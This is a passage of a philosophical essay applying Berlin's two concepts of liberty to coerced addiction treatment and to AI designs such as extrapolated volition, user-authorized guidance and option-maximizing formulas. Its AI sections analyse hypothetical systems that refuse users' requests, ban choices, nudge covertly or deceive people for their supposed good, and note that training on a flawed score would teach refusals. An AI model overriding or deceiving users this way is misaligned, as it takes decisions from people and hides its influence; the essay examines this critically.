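Levy has since moved to gentler language. In *Scaffolding informed consent*, Wilkinson and Levy (2024) stress how much people depend on others for what they know, and describe the help patients need as "scaffolding". The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, in *Why autonomy needs help*, calls autonomy "fundamentally inadequate" in healthcare and wants doctors to supplement it with paternalism based on their experience. Caplan's argument is blunter than Levy's, but he at least admits that the patient gives something up.

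### Compulsory treatment for addiction

Caplan (2008), in *Denying autonomy in order to create it*, had earlier made a case much closer to Rousseau's phrase by defending forced treatment for addicts. The debate centred on naltrexone, which blocks the effects of heroin and which a doctor can implant under the skin for months at a time. Caplan argued that cravings leave an addict unable to run his life, so a treatment that stops them would give him back more freedom than it takes. He concedes in the title that the treatment denies autonomy, so he is defending an exchange rather than what Berlin called impersonation, the claim that the addict's real self already wants the treatment. The family who locked up their addicted son could defend what they did in the same way.

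Critics of this argument said that addicts can still make decisions, that the cravings return when the drug wears off, and that the same reasoning would let doctors overrule people who eat too much. The treatment can also be dangerous, because a patient who stops taking heroin loses his tolerance for it, and a dose he used to survive may kill him. *Shades of grey*, a paper on alcohol-related brain damage, describes the underlying philosophical dispute over whether addicts are autonomous. Louis Charland holds that addiction changes people's values so much that they can't competently consent to a prescription of heroin. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu hold that addictive desires are ordinary desires for pleasure, only stronger, and that addicts remain fully autonomous.

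Some psychiatrists use this reasoning. In *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment*, an interview study, a Swedish specialist said that involuntary treatment is in the end "about restoring the patient's autonomy". That aim makes sense if a patient is psychotic and the treatment gives him back the ability to decide. Other reasons given in the study were about following what the psychiatrist presumed to be the patient's true will. This is Berlin's fourth step, unless the psychiatrist is relying on something the patient said when he was well.

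Governments mostly give reasons other than freedom for forcing addicts into treatment. *Perceived coercion to enter treatment among involuntarily and voluntarily admitted patients* cites a survey in which 73 of 90 countries had some form of compulsory commitment for substance use, and in every case the stated aim was to protect a vulnerable person from self-destruction. *Coerced addiction treatment* reports that discussions of coercion have centred on public health, economic productivity, crime and infectious disease, and that autonomy has played little part in studies of recovery. So most of this coercion would probably exist even if nobody had ever thought of freedom as self-mastery.

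Whether forced treatment creates autonomy is partly a factual question, and the evidence is poor. *Mandatory treatment for methamphetamine use in Australia* distinguishes people who have no choice from people who must choose between treatment and a penalty such as prison. Much of the research concerns the second group. In *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders*, Campbell, Cowie and colleagues (2026) found 11 controlled studies of court-ordered treatment outside prison, with 4,643 participants. Seven were randomized trials, and all of them involved drug and alcohol courts in rich countries. Depression was about as common with a treatment order as without one (risk ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.10). The comparison of positive drug tests included ten people. Campbell and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and concluded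 that nobody can yet judge whether the orders improve health and well-being.

*Mandatory substance use treatment for justice-involved persons in Germany* summarizes an older review of nine studies, which was no more encouraging. Three studies found no difference in drug use, two found equivocal improvements but had no control groups, two found benefits and two found more reoffending. Compulsory psychiatric treatment in the community has been studied more. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 41 studies that found no consistent reduction in readmissions or time spent in hospital.

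Defenders of compulsion often compare forced patients with volunteers. In 1998 the psychiatrist Sally Satel wrote in *For Addicts, Force Is the Best Medicine* that coerced addicts do at least as well as people who enter treatment by choice. A Norwegian study, *Improved drug-use patterns at 6 months post-discharge*, looked at both kinds of patient after they left hospital. But people tend to enter hospital when things are at their worst, so many would have improved somewhat anyway. To find out what the compulsion achieved, researchers need to compare forced patients with similar people who were not forced.

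None of the studies that Campbell and colleagues found reported people's quality of life or overall functioning, let alone whether they governed their lives by their own values. Confining an addict for three months certainly takes away his freedom for that time. It might give him thirty years of freedom afterward, as his family hopes, but the research doesn't show how likely that is.

### Doctrine and coercion side by side

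The table below separates severe coercion, such as execution by firing squad, from mild coercion, such as enforcing school attendance, and from no coercion.

| | Severe coercion | Mild coercion or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Appeal to true freedom or autonomy** | Robespierre's government; the Soviet Union; forced addiction treatment as Caplan defends it | Green's labour and education laws; Levy's proposals for patients |
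| **No such appeal** | Despotism over "barbarians" as Mill defends it; commitment laws that aim only to protect addicts | Ordinary informed consent; Narveson's rule against overriding preferences |

Berlin could accept that the doctrine can exist without severe coercion, as Green shows, and that someone can defend despotism without the doctrine, as Mill shows. Berlin predicted only that the doctrine makes coercion more likely, and testing that requires comparing how often governments with and without it were brutal. Suppose a historian studied 100 governments, of which 20 preached positive liberty. If 10 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80 were brutal, the rate would be 50% in each group and the doctrine would have made no visible difference, though a book about the 10 would still make Berlin look right. If 15 of the 20 were brutal and the other group's rate stayed the same, he would have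 some support. A handful of famous cases can't supply these rates, especially since people pick Robespierre as an example because he was brutal.

Even a real difference in rates might have another explanation. Revolutions tend to produce both grand theories of freedom and frightened governments, and rulers who have already decided to coerce may adopt such a theory afterwards. Finding decisions that the reasoning changed would be more informative. Robespierre's treatment of the moderates may be an example, because his theory of virtue gave him a reason, which the war alone did not, to treat them as enemies.

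Medicine is a more promising place than politics to look for coercion in the name of freedom. Most doctors now accept that a patient has the right to decide on her own treatment, even when they want to overrule her for the sake of her health. Doctors could use Caplan's argument to get around that right, because the argument is based on autonomy, which the right protects. A doctor who would never force treatment on someone for his health might therefore do it for his autonomy. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians identical cases, describing the treatment to some as good for the patient's health and to others as restoring his autonomy, and comparing how many in each group would compel him to have it.

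## Does an AI that promotes autonomy repeat the argument?

A psychiatrist who bases treatment on a patient's presumed true will has to guess what that will is. Some AI researchers have proposed systems that would infer a person's true will from far more information than a psychiatrist has, or help the person work it out. One proposed AI would act on what people would want if they were wiser, another would hold users to goals they had set for themselves, and a third would only ask users questions. These designs differ in how many of Berlin's five steps they take.

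### Acting on the wishes people would have

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, asked what such an AI should aim at. He thought that simply carrying out people's requests could be disastrous. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B.

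Someone who knows the diamond is in box B could tell Fred, or open the boxes and let him look. The helper could also hand him box B without a word, or secretly move the diamond into box A. Fred gets the diamond in every case, so a helper who considered only Fred's volition would have little reason to prefer telling him.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It would act where the predicted wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. It would also look at why people want things. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but the AI finds that his real motive is hatred, and that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

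This is the most respectable form of Berlin's second step, since the Fred who condemns hatred counts as more truly Fred than the one who feels it. The design includes the third step, because the AI knows more than Fred does. Yudkowsky also noticed how easily people take the fourth. A Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one that we say "Fred wants box B" and forget that we have imagined a better-informed Fred.

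He called the gap between a person's decision and his extrapolated volition "distance". At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with his volition once someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would agree only after a long education. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Claiming to know Fred's volition at a short distance does little harm, because anyone can check the claim by asking him. But an AI that acted on a wish Fred couldn't understand, and called it his, would be doing what Berlin accused rulers of doing, with even less connection to the actual man.

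Yudkowsky saw the danger of humans doing this to one another. He wrote that people should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he exempted the AI from this rule because "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies."

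His reasons for the rule are that humans extrapolate unreliably and have evolved to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". A machine might have neither fault. But if Fred's protest counts because it is his life, which is roughly Narveson's point about patients, it counts against a machine too. Yudkowsky's best case for the exemption is a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway, which Yudkowsky thinks is hardly better than shooting Fred. That is a good reason for the genie to refuse, but it can do so without claiming that Fred had wished for something else.

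The proposal also has a collective self. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes Rousseau's general will as partly the decision each person would reach after due reflection, which is close to an extrapolated volition. But Rousseau's citizens had to vote, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) stresses that they take part in forming the general will and commit themselves to it, and are not just "data generators" for it. Yudkowsky's AI would infer people's wishes from a model of their minds, and direct voting would take over only once people were "grown enough to handle it". He considered it an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god". That is true only if the predicted wishes are already humanity's own, which is the fourth step of the argument again.

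On the fifth step he was more honest than the rulers Berlin had in mind. When a correspondent worried that the AI could coerce individuals, he agreed, and said that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to write a list of rights into the starting design because he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote ten. His main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and can switch it off. He had also proposed that the AI should need much more agreement to steer people towards something than to stop a disaster, but he made that rule optional before publishing.

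Yudkowsky added that the extrapolated volition of humankind has "no moral authority" and that he would feel no duty to change his opinions to match it. Yet in the same answer he called it silly, and even harmful, to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be "rationalizing counterarguments against a good answer". Berlin's ruler reasoned the same way when he took an objection as a sign that the objector was irrational.

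Later writers have been warier. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on the idea, recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the underlying picture, in which an AI must discover a hidden goal for humanity. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should aim at, points out that such an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealized people endorse some benevolent deception. On this theory, the people deceived would have no grounds for complaint, because their idealized selves had agreed to it.

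### Guidance that users authorize

*Positive Alignment*, a 2026 paper by researchers at several universities and AI companies, does not assume that everyone's good converges on one endpoint. It proposes AI that helps people flourish by their own standards. It contrasts "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. The paper compares the AI it proposes to a good lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her. Under its proposal, people who just want an assistant that follows instructions can have one.

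An AI that promotes autonomy best suits someone like the smoker who hates her craving. She could tell her car in January that she wants to quit and ask it to remind her of this whenever she sets off for the tobacco shop. If the car reminds her in March, it is relying on something she actually said, so it does not need Berlin's fourth step.

Suppose she hears the reminder and says she wants to go anyway. *Positive Alignment* calls for training that lets models resist short-term preferences "when needed" if they conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. But a request in March that contradicts a goal from January may be a lapse or a change of mind, and the two can sound alike. A system that decides which it is makes a judgment the user never delegated to it. If the car takes her to the shop, it does not use her consent in January to overrule her in March. If it refuses, it is in the position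 of Odysseus's crew and would need, as they had, a clear instruction to ignore later ones.

Much also depends on the word "stated", because Ruth has never said that she wants to quit. The same paper describes possible memory systems that put reflective values ahead of impulsive requests and act as "curators of the user's flourishing". Such a system might infer from ten years of Ruth's messages that she values her health, and conclude that her requests for cigarettes are impulses. She agreed to use the system, but it would then be guiding her towards a goal she never set.

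### When agreement proves little

Even a clear yes may not show that a choice is autonomous. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, studied the risks of AI systems that talk to people like caring friends. A user whose partner is coercing her may state her decision firmly, and a user who has gradually stopped thinking for herself may be entirely happy with the arrangement. Both appear to consent. "Surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy", they conclude. They would look instead at how the person reached the decision: whether she had real alternatives, whether the reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed. This is close to the content-neutral account of autonomy.

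For a yes to be no evidence at all of autonomy, people who have lost control of their decisions would have to say yes as often as people who haven't. But the warning is sound, and it weakens the defence that a system must be respecting autonomy because its users agreed to it.

Discounting a user's agreement could also be dangerous. A system that gives no weight to a yes might give none to a no either, and then nothing Ruth said could count against its view of her. Robespierre's deputies were in that position. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues say a system should never treat agreement as authorization, and should treat a user's own account of her situation as evidence rather than as a symptom. They also want any judgment about a user to expire with the situation that prompted it, because a lasting label such as "vulnerable" becomes an excuse for overriding what she says about her needs.

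Together these rules suggest that a system should question a user's yes more readily than her no, because doubting her no gives it more permission to act on her, while doubting her yes gives it less. This distinction fails when the user is content, because "I like things as they are, leave me alone" is both a yes to the arrangement and a no to any attempt to change it.

### An assistant that asks questions

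The philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that AI should work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that the student has faced the important questions and then leaves her to answer them. In one of his examples, someone who thinks that knowledge is a true belief for which we have good reasons is asked about a man who correctly reads the time as noon from a watch that happens to have stopped at twelve. Does the man know that it is noon? Most people decide that he doesn't and revise their view, and the new view is their own no matter who asked the question.

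An assistant like this might ask Ruth whether she would still smoke if her daughter took it up. If Ruth thinks about it and says yes, the conversation has succeeded. The ordinary Ruth's answer is the one that counts, so the assistant doesn't need to appeal to a higher self or say what she has secretly chosen. But it does rely on a modest version of the third step, because it claims to know which questions are worth her time.

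That claim gives it some power. The lung doctor could ask Ruth twenty honest questions about cancer and none about the evenings she enjoys on the balcony. A tutor's own opinions also affect which questions he thinks are central. Koralus warns, "The sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher." His remedy is that the assistant must itself be seeking the truth, which a user will find hard to verify.

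His standard for judgments creates a less obvious problem. On his theory, a judgment is in good order if it would survive the relevant questions, even if nobody has asked them. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry and picking fish and vegetables, as he would have done after long reflection, unless a banner advertising the most popular dish distracts him. He also wants the assistant to spare the user mental effort. The easiest way to do that would be to order the fish without asking, since the assistant can already identify which choice would survive the questions. It would then treat what he would choose as what he has chosen. The design avoids Berlin's argument only as long as the user actually answers its questions.

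| Berlin's step | Yudkowsky | *Positive Alignment* | Koralus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom is self-mastery | Implied: humanity should run its own future | Yes, as self-directed flourishing | Yes, as owning one's judgments |
| 2. Only the higher self counts | Mostly; present wishes count for something | Reflective goals come before impulses | No |
| 3. Others may know better what it wants | Yes | Yes, as a good adviser does | Only which questions to ask |
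| 4. So the person has already chosen it | Yes | Only if the system infers goals or ignores a change of mind | Only if the system skips the questions |
| 5. So compulsion is liberation | Admits coercion, but says humanity stays in charge | Depends on how the system scores a refusal | No |

### How a system counts an override

Suppose the smoker takes 100 trips a month in her car, ten of them to the tobacco shop. The car's developer wants to support her autonomy, so it scores the car by how many of the 100 trips match what she would want on reflection. The score is 90. Then the car starts refusing the ten tobacco trips, and the score rises to 100. The score doesn't count the ten times she asked to go somewhere and could not.

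The system records the override as a gain in freedom and does not record the loss, which is exactly what Berlin objected to. This happens even if nobody in the company believes in an occult rational self, as long as someone has defined autonomy as acting on one's reflective goals and then measured it.

A second car could refuse the same ten trips but record each refusal as a loss. Suppose each refusal subtracts *c* points, and a reminder alone would persuade her to skip six of the ten trips. Reminding her scores 96 and refusing all ten scores 100 − 10*c*, so refusing is better only if *c* is less than 0.4. The first car in effect sets *c* at zero, so it will always refuse, even if reminders would work on nine trips out of ten. The second car's developer has to choose a value for *c* and can get it wrong, but other people can see the value and argue about it.

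This matters more if developers train a system on the score. A system that scores higher for refusing will learn to refuse more, without any wish to dominate anyone. *Positive Alignment* suggests several signs of future well-being that researchers could track, including a shift in the user's desires from impulsive to reflective ones. That shift is real if the smoker comes to want cigarettes less. But if researchers look only at the requests the car carries out, they will see the same shift when it refuses her impulsive ones. They would have to count all her requests, including those the car refused.

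An AI that maximizes autonomy need not repeat the argument Berlin warned about. It could weigh the autonomy a person loses against the autonomy they gain, as the addict's family did when they gave up three months of his freedom in the hope of giving him thirty years of it. It repeats the argument if its definition of autonomy counts that loss as zero. Developers can check for this by testing whether the autonomy score falls when the system blocks something a user has asked for and still wants.

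An AI can accurately record every time it overrules someone and still be unsafe, because it could give refusals so little weight that it overrules people all day. Krook (2025) takes the opposite extreme in *When Autonomy Breaks*, arguing that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. That is plausible for a whole life under someone else's control, but applied to each single interference, it would stop a passer-by from holding back the man at the unsafe bridge. Between these extremes, an AI would need something like Berlin's frontiers, limits that it may not cross even when it calculates that the benefits outweigh the loss of freedom.

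### Differences between an AI and a state

Berlin was writing about rulers, and an AI may differ from them in ways that matter. For example, it may really know better. An official who claims to know what Ruth needs is usually guessing, but an AI that has read her medical records and all her messages may not be. Krook imagines an AI that acts in people's best interests and decides so well that anyone who insists on choosing for himself does worse. He compares this to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who can't manage them himself.

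If an AI were this good, Berlin's third step would be true. The fourth would still be false, because the AI's knowing that the diamond is in box B doesn't mean that Fred asked for box B. An AI that knows so much should also be good at explaining, so it could usually show Fred where the diamond is. The exceptions are emergencies and wishes so distant that Fred could not follow the explanation. But if he can't follow it, he also can't tell whether the AI has misunderstood him.

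An AI also has no police and may not need any, because it can influence people by setting a default or wording a suggestion warmly while leaving every option open. By Berlin's definition this isn't coercion, so there is no compulsion to relabel as freedom. Koralus thinks such methods are dangerous for other reasons. If an employer enrols everyone in the same pension plan by default, workers who dislike it can complain together, but people whom an AI steers in different ways have no common experience to complain about. They may have only a general notice that their assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest". A rule that an AI applies to one user also lacks the protection that Rousseau saw in laws that bind everyone.

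Koralus's phrase "soft totalitarianism" may overstate what nudges can do. He cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But he also cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so an assistant that can talk may be much more persuasive than a default on a form. Assistants also increasingly act for people, and one that pays bills and books trains can block a choice by not carrying it out. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that both of Berlin's concepts of liberty miss a kind of unfreedom that matters for AI and can exist even when nobody interferes.

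A personal assistant serves one user, so it has no nation or class in whose name it could overrule her. But proposals for governing very powerful AI often do appeal to a collective self. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) argues that such systems should aim at the "will of humanity", because any other target risks suppressing humanity's agency to pursue the future it wants. The aim is democratic, but a woman whose own wishes lost out would hear that humanity's agency had grown, and might reasonably question whether hers had.

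Separate assistants can also act alike without any collective aim. According to *Positive Alignment*, more than a billion people use AI systems every month, and many of them get advice from the same few models. If one model advised a billion people and misjudged only 1% of them, it would misjudge ten million. Shared advice removes the independence that Condorcet's theorem relies on. If all 101 of his voters follow one assistant that is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 55% of the time instead of 84%. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, argues that systems controlled by a few large companies erode people's personal and collective will in this broader sense, and warns of "technological despotism".

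Rulers also profit from ruling, while an AI has no fortune or family to enrich. This removes one of Constant's worries, that those who command in everyone's name may gain by making their rule harsher. But the company that owns the AI may still profit if users depend on it. Berlin's argument also doesn't depend on rulers being corrupt. Fichte sincerely wanted to educate people, and a doctor can grab Ruth's steering wheel out of kindness. Rousseau made his ideal lawgiver free of human passions and still gave him no power to pass laws. If developers train an AI on a score that rewards overriding people's choices, the training can lead it to override them, as ambition can lead a ruler to.

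The most important difference is probably that users can leave. Denis had a house and an elderly mother in the town, but Ruth can delete an app in ten seconds. Koralus would make leaving easier still, because he wants people to own their assistants, keep their data private and choose among competing products. Users who dislike being steered could then switch to an assistant that doesn't do it, which would limit all but the most subtle systems.

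But people only leave if they notice something wrong. Someone whose assistant quietly drops her impulsive requests may think it is a bit unreliable. Koralus points out that relying on an assistant may also change the standards by which she judges it, including whether to keep using it. After several years she might find it hard to manage without one, and rival products might run on the same model. No one could leave a superintelligence that acted on humanity's extrapolated volition. Citizens who can't leave a state can at least vote, but users usually have no vote on how their assistant behaves.

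### The user who hands over every decision

The user who told her assistant to make every decision for her, and never to explain, is a hard case for all these designs. An AI that followed her extrapolated volition would predict what she would want if she were wiser. It might conclude that she would then want to run her own life, refuse her request, and tell her that it was doing what she really wanted. The AI would be repeating the argument Berlin warned about, because it would overrule her choice to make her decide for herself.

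The assistant could also obey her and report that her autonomy was intact, since she had chosen the arrangement. *Positive Alignment* comes close to allowing this, because she has authorized everything. But a man who sells himself into slavery is still a slave, and the assistant now picks her job and her friends even though she asked it to. It should record a loss whether it obeys, because she now decides much less than she did, or refuses, because it turned down a request about her own life.

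Obeying her, on conditions, seems the better choice. She banned only explanations, so the assistant could begin as Koralus suggests, by asking a few questions that she has to answer herself, such as whether she would want to know before it ended a friendship and which decisions she would be angry to have missed. If she says that she doesn't care, it can start with her dinners and her diary. It should keep a list of what it decided and why, which she never has to open, and give back any decision as soon as she asks for it.

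The AI should also ask her every month or so whether she wants to continue. She may find this annoying, and it goes slightly against what she asked for, so it should be recorded as a small interference. Rousseau thought it absurd for the will to bind itself for the future, and her agreement in January is a weak reason for the AI to decide in December whom she may see at Christmas.

Her answers may become less informative over time. Xu and colleagues describe small delegations adding up to a transfer of agency, and Krook expects people to lose the skill of deciding as they stop using it. After five years, she might say yes mainly because she can no longer imagine anything else. That is a good reason for the assistant to offer her some easy decisions to practise on and to mention that her sister has been asking after her, but it is not evidence that she secretly wants to stop. If she hears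 all this and tells it to carry on, the assistant may still decline to choose a husband for her, but it should say that the refusal is its own decision, not hers.

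## Does negative liberty avoid the problem?

An AI built to respect negative liberty would have less trouble with this user. Her request concerns only her own life and nobody is forcing her to make it, so the AI would do as she says. Whether such an AI would also avoid the reasoning Berlin attacked depends on how its developers use the idea. They could forbid the AI from blocking people's choices, or they could have it try to leave people with as many choices as possible. Under the second approach, the AI could block a choice if doing so left people with more choices overall.

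### A limit on what the AI may do

Theorists of negative liberty reject the first of the five steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they deny that a person's freedom has any necessary connection with her desires. Ruth is free to turn right if nobody stops her, whether she loves cigarettes, hates them or has never tried one. We can know whether she is free without knowing what she really wants, so claiming to know her wants better than she does can't show that she is unfree. Her doctor can still tell her that smoking will kill her, and can even argue that he ought to take the wheel, but he can't claim that doing so would set her free.

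A car that worked on this basis might never stop a passenger from going where she asks to go unless she is about to harm somebody else. To follow that rule, it needs to know what she asked for and what it is about to do, but it doesn't need her medical records or a theory of her higher self. The rule must refer to the ordinary Ruth, because Berlin admitted that a jailer could misuse negative liberty in the same way, by redefining the person whom others must leave alone.

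In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) defends limits of this kind. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and would kill everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would have a similar reason to kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. So giving Clippy a nicer goal would not make it safe. Decent people differ from Clippy partly because they leave others alone, even when they could put other people's things to better use.

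Carlsmith imagines people whose favourite hobby is making paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their backyards. Liberals would leave them alone, as they would stamp collectors, Mormons and a man who watches trashy television while drunk. He uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. He thinks that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilization of paperclip makers, with the power to take it over, should mostly let them carry on.

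The paperclip makers don't have to be rational or authentic to deserve this. An AI that followed the same norm could be certain that Ruth's evenings on the balcony were a waste of her life and still have no right to end them. The norm also protects her when the AI is wrong. Suppose a car that acts on its own judgment refuses 100 trips, 90 that she would have regretted and ten that she wouldn't. A car that may not act on its judgment would take her on all 100. Someone who cares mostly about her health may prefer the first car.

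The limit still allows help. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that if a bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, others should warn the man who wants to cross and then let him cross, because only he can judge whether his reason is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too absorbed to think clearly. Smoking is a danger of this sort, so the car may warn Ruth and then drive her to the shop.

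Mill also thought the law could make sellers label poisons without violating anyone's liberty, since "the buyer cannot wish not to know" what he has bought. This is a minor example of the reasoning a limit should rule out, because some buyers do wish not to know, like the user who banned explanations. Labels are still a good idea, but a better defence is that they burden such buyers very little.

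A limit has to cover more than outright blocking. Mill objected to taxes designed to make alcohol harder to get, because a higher price is a prohibition for anyone who can't pay it. A car that always took 40 minutes to reach the tobacco shop would discourage Ruth in the same way. Refusals are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person trapped at home by a snow drift that a neighbour could easily clear. Some theorists say the neighbour's inaction doesn't make the trapped person unfree, and others say it does if the neighbour is responsible for that person or could remove the obstacle with little effort. The car's refusal to go to the shop hardly matters if Ruth can drive it herself, but it is much like locking the door if the car has no steering wheel and no other car will come.

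A theorist of negative liberty can count manipulation as a loss of freedom, even though an AI that talks someone out of a choice leaves the option open. The encyclopedia distinguishes where an obstacle lies from who put it there. A phobia lies in the mind whether it is inborn or deliberately induced by another person, but a theorist of negative liberty can count only the induced one as unfreedom. This distinction suits a rule about an AI's own conduct. The system has to avoid lying to Ruth, hiding things from her or conditioning her, and it can know whether it has done so without investigating where her taste for cigarettes came from or judging whether any of her desires is authentic.

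Carlsmith admits that boundaries are hard to draw. Someone has to decide when a thing becomes somebody's property, how much a parent may control a child, and whether a government may tax the rich to help the poor. A commenter on the essay adds that boundaries do little to distinguish abusing a child from sending it to school or having it vaccinated. People usually make that distinction by appealing to harm. These problems are worse for a government than for a personal assistant, because most requests to an assistant mainly affect the person making them.

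Carlsmith also accepts, as most people would, that it can be right to cross a boundary to stop something terrible on the other side, such as child abuse or genocide. But an AI that may interfere in order to prevent interference has to weigh the interference it commits against the interference it prevents, and it could easily become an AI that tries to minimize all the interference in the world. The same commenter calls such a system a "boundary-maximizer" and expects that people would learn to describe anything they liked as a violation of their boundaries, so that the AI would take their side. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between treating other people's rights as "side constraints" on what one may do and aiming to minimize violations by everybody, which sometimes means violating one person's rights to protect two others.

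### Counting what people could do

Defenders of negative liberty have always accepted some interference for the sake of freedom. Berlin wrote that the classical English philosophers would curtail freedom in the interests of "freedom itself", because "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". But he doubted that anyone could add up the freedom gained and lost, since possible actions can't be counted like apples. He thought a person's freedom depends on how many actions are open to her, how hard each would be, how much each matters in her life, how far other people have opened or closed each one, and how her society values them. He called it logically absurd to ask whether an arrangement would add more to one man's liberty than to the liberty of three others "added together". He accepted only rough comparisons between whole ways of life, such as the claim that the average Swede was a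 good deal freer than the average Romanian.

An AI that maximizes people's options needs a more exact measure of them. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For every goal a person might have, the AI estimates how likely she would be to reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. It applies an exponent to each estimate (they suggest 2) and adds up the results. The base-2 logarithm of the sum is her power, measured in bits. If she could certainly reach any one of *k* goals, her power is log₂ *k*, so two goals give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. Squaring the estimates favours reliability. Two certain goals add up to 2, or 1 bit, but four goals with a 50% chance each add up to only 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits.

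Heitzig and Potham deliberately left what people actually want out of the formula, because people's goals change and an AI can't reliably infer them. Their AI does need a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, but it forms no belief about which goals they have, so it could never claim that Ruth's true self wants to be at the station. In this respect it is the opposite of Yudkowsky's proposal.

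In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot in a small grid world. A simulated person wanted to reach a green square but could not open the locked door in the way. Nobody told the robot about the green square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside so the person could get past.

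The newer paper derives other good habits from the formula. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI asks for one confirmation before it does something irreversible, and then obeys. It makes binding promises about its own behaviour because these help people plan. The formula also protects the weakest. At the parameter setting Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, if two people each have a choice between two things, no gain for one can justify taking away the other's last choice. The protection weakens as more people gain. To protect one person's last choice against gains to a billion others, developers would have to raise the parameter from 1 to about 30.

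Some of the formula's other effects are less obviously good. When people choose carelessly from long lists, an AI following the formula would shorten the list. With a moderate value of 3 for how carefully the person chooses, it would offer about 19 options even if it could offer a thousand. Restaurants also limit what they offer, but diners can see that there are other restaurants.

### The vow

An AI that increases options could end up taking one away. For example, suppose Martin can do any of eight things this year, one of which is to take a binding vow and join a closed religious order. If he takes the vow, he will have two options next year. Otherwise, he will have the same eight. The AI can leave him alone, or it can make the vow impossible, which leaves him seven options in both years. For simplicity, assume the AI adds up his bits over the two years.

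| | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin is free to take the vow but doesn't | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Martin takes the vow | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The AI bans the vow | 2.81 | 2.81 | 5.61 |

If the chance that Martin takes the vow is *p*, leaving him alone scores 6 − 2*p* on average. The ban scores 5.61 whatever he would have done, so it scores higher when *p* is above about 0.19.

Unlike this sum, Heitzig and Potham's own formula penalizes power that is unevenly spread over time. With its three aversion parameters set to 1, and next year counting nearly as much as this year, the AI in effect adds 1/*k* for each year and tries to keep the total low. The total is 0.25 + 0.375*p* if the AI leaves Martin alone and 2/7, or about 0.286, under the ban, so the AI chooses the ban when *p* is greater than about 0.095.

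The AI doesn't know Martin's goals, but it can estimate how likely he is to take the vow. The more likely he is to take it, the stronger the AI's reason to stop him. If there is a 5% chance that he will take it, the AI leaves him free to do so. If he is certain to take it, the AI bans the vow, because the ban scores 5.61 and leaving him alone scores 4.

The AI isn't reasoning in the way Berlin described. It doesn't claim that Martin secretly wants to stay out of the order, and it records the ban as a loss to him of 0.19 bits a year. It coerces him because the total still favours coercion after that loss is counted honestly. It resembles the addict's family in this respect, but Martin isn't ill and hasn't lost control of anything.

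The AI might find a gentler option than a ban. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Martin will take the vow, and a compulsory trial year would cut this to 10% without removing any options. Leaving him alone scores 5.4, the ban 5.61 and the trial year 5.8, so the AI chooses the trial year. That is sensible, and religious orders usually require a trial period themselves. But if Martin still wants the vow when the year ends, the calculation favours a ban again.

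Cigarettes can be treated like the vow, because someone who dies at 60 has no options at 70. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI able to give someone the means of harming themselves would weigh the extra options now against the possible loss later, and would hand over the means only if the person will most probably not use them for harm. So their AI would drive a non-smoker to the tobacco shop, but might well refuse to drive Ruth, who enjoys smoking and intends to continue.

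Heitzig and Potham mention that developers could use the formula as a constraint on an AI with some other goal. Developers might require, for example, that people's total long-term power never fall below its starting level. This requirement limits the state of the world rather than the AI's actions. If Martin's vow would lower the total, the AI must stop him. A rule that forbids the AI itself to remove people's options would let him take the vow.

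### Side effects

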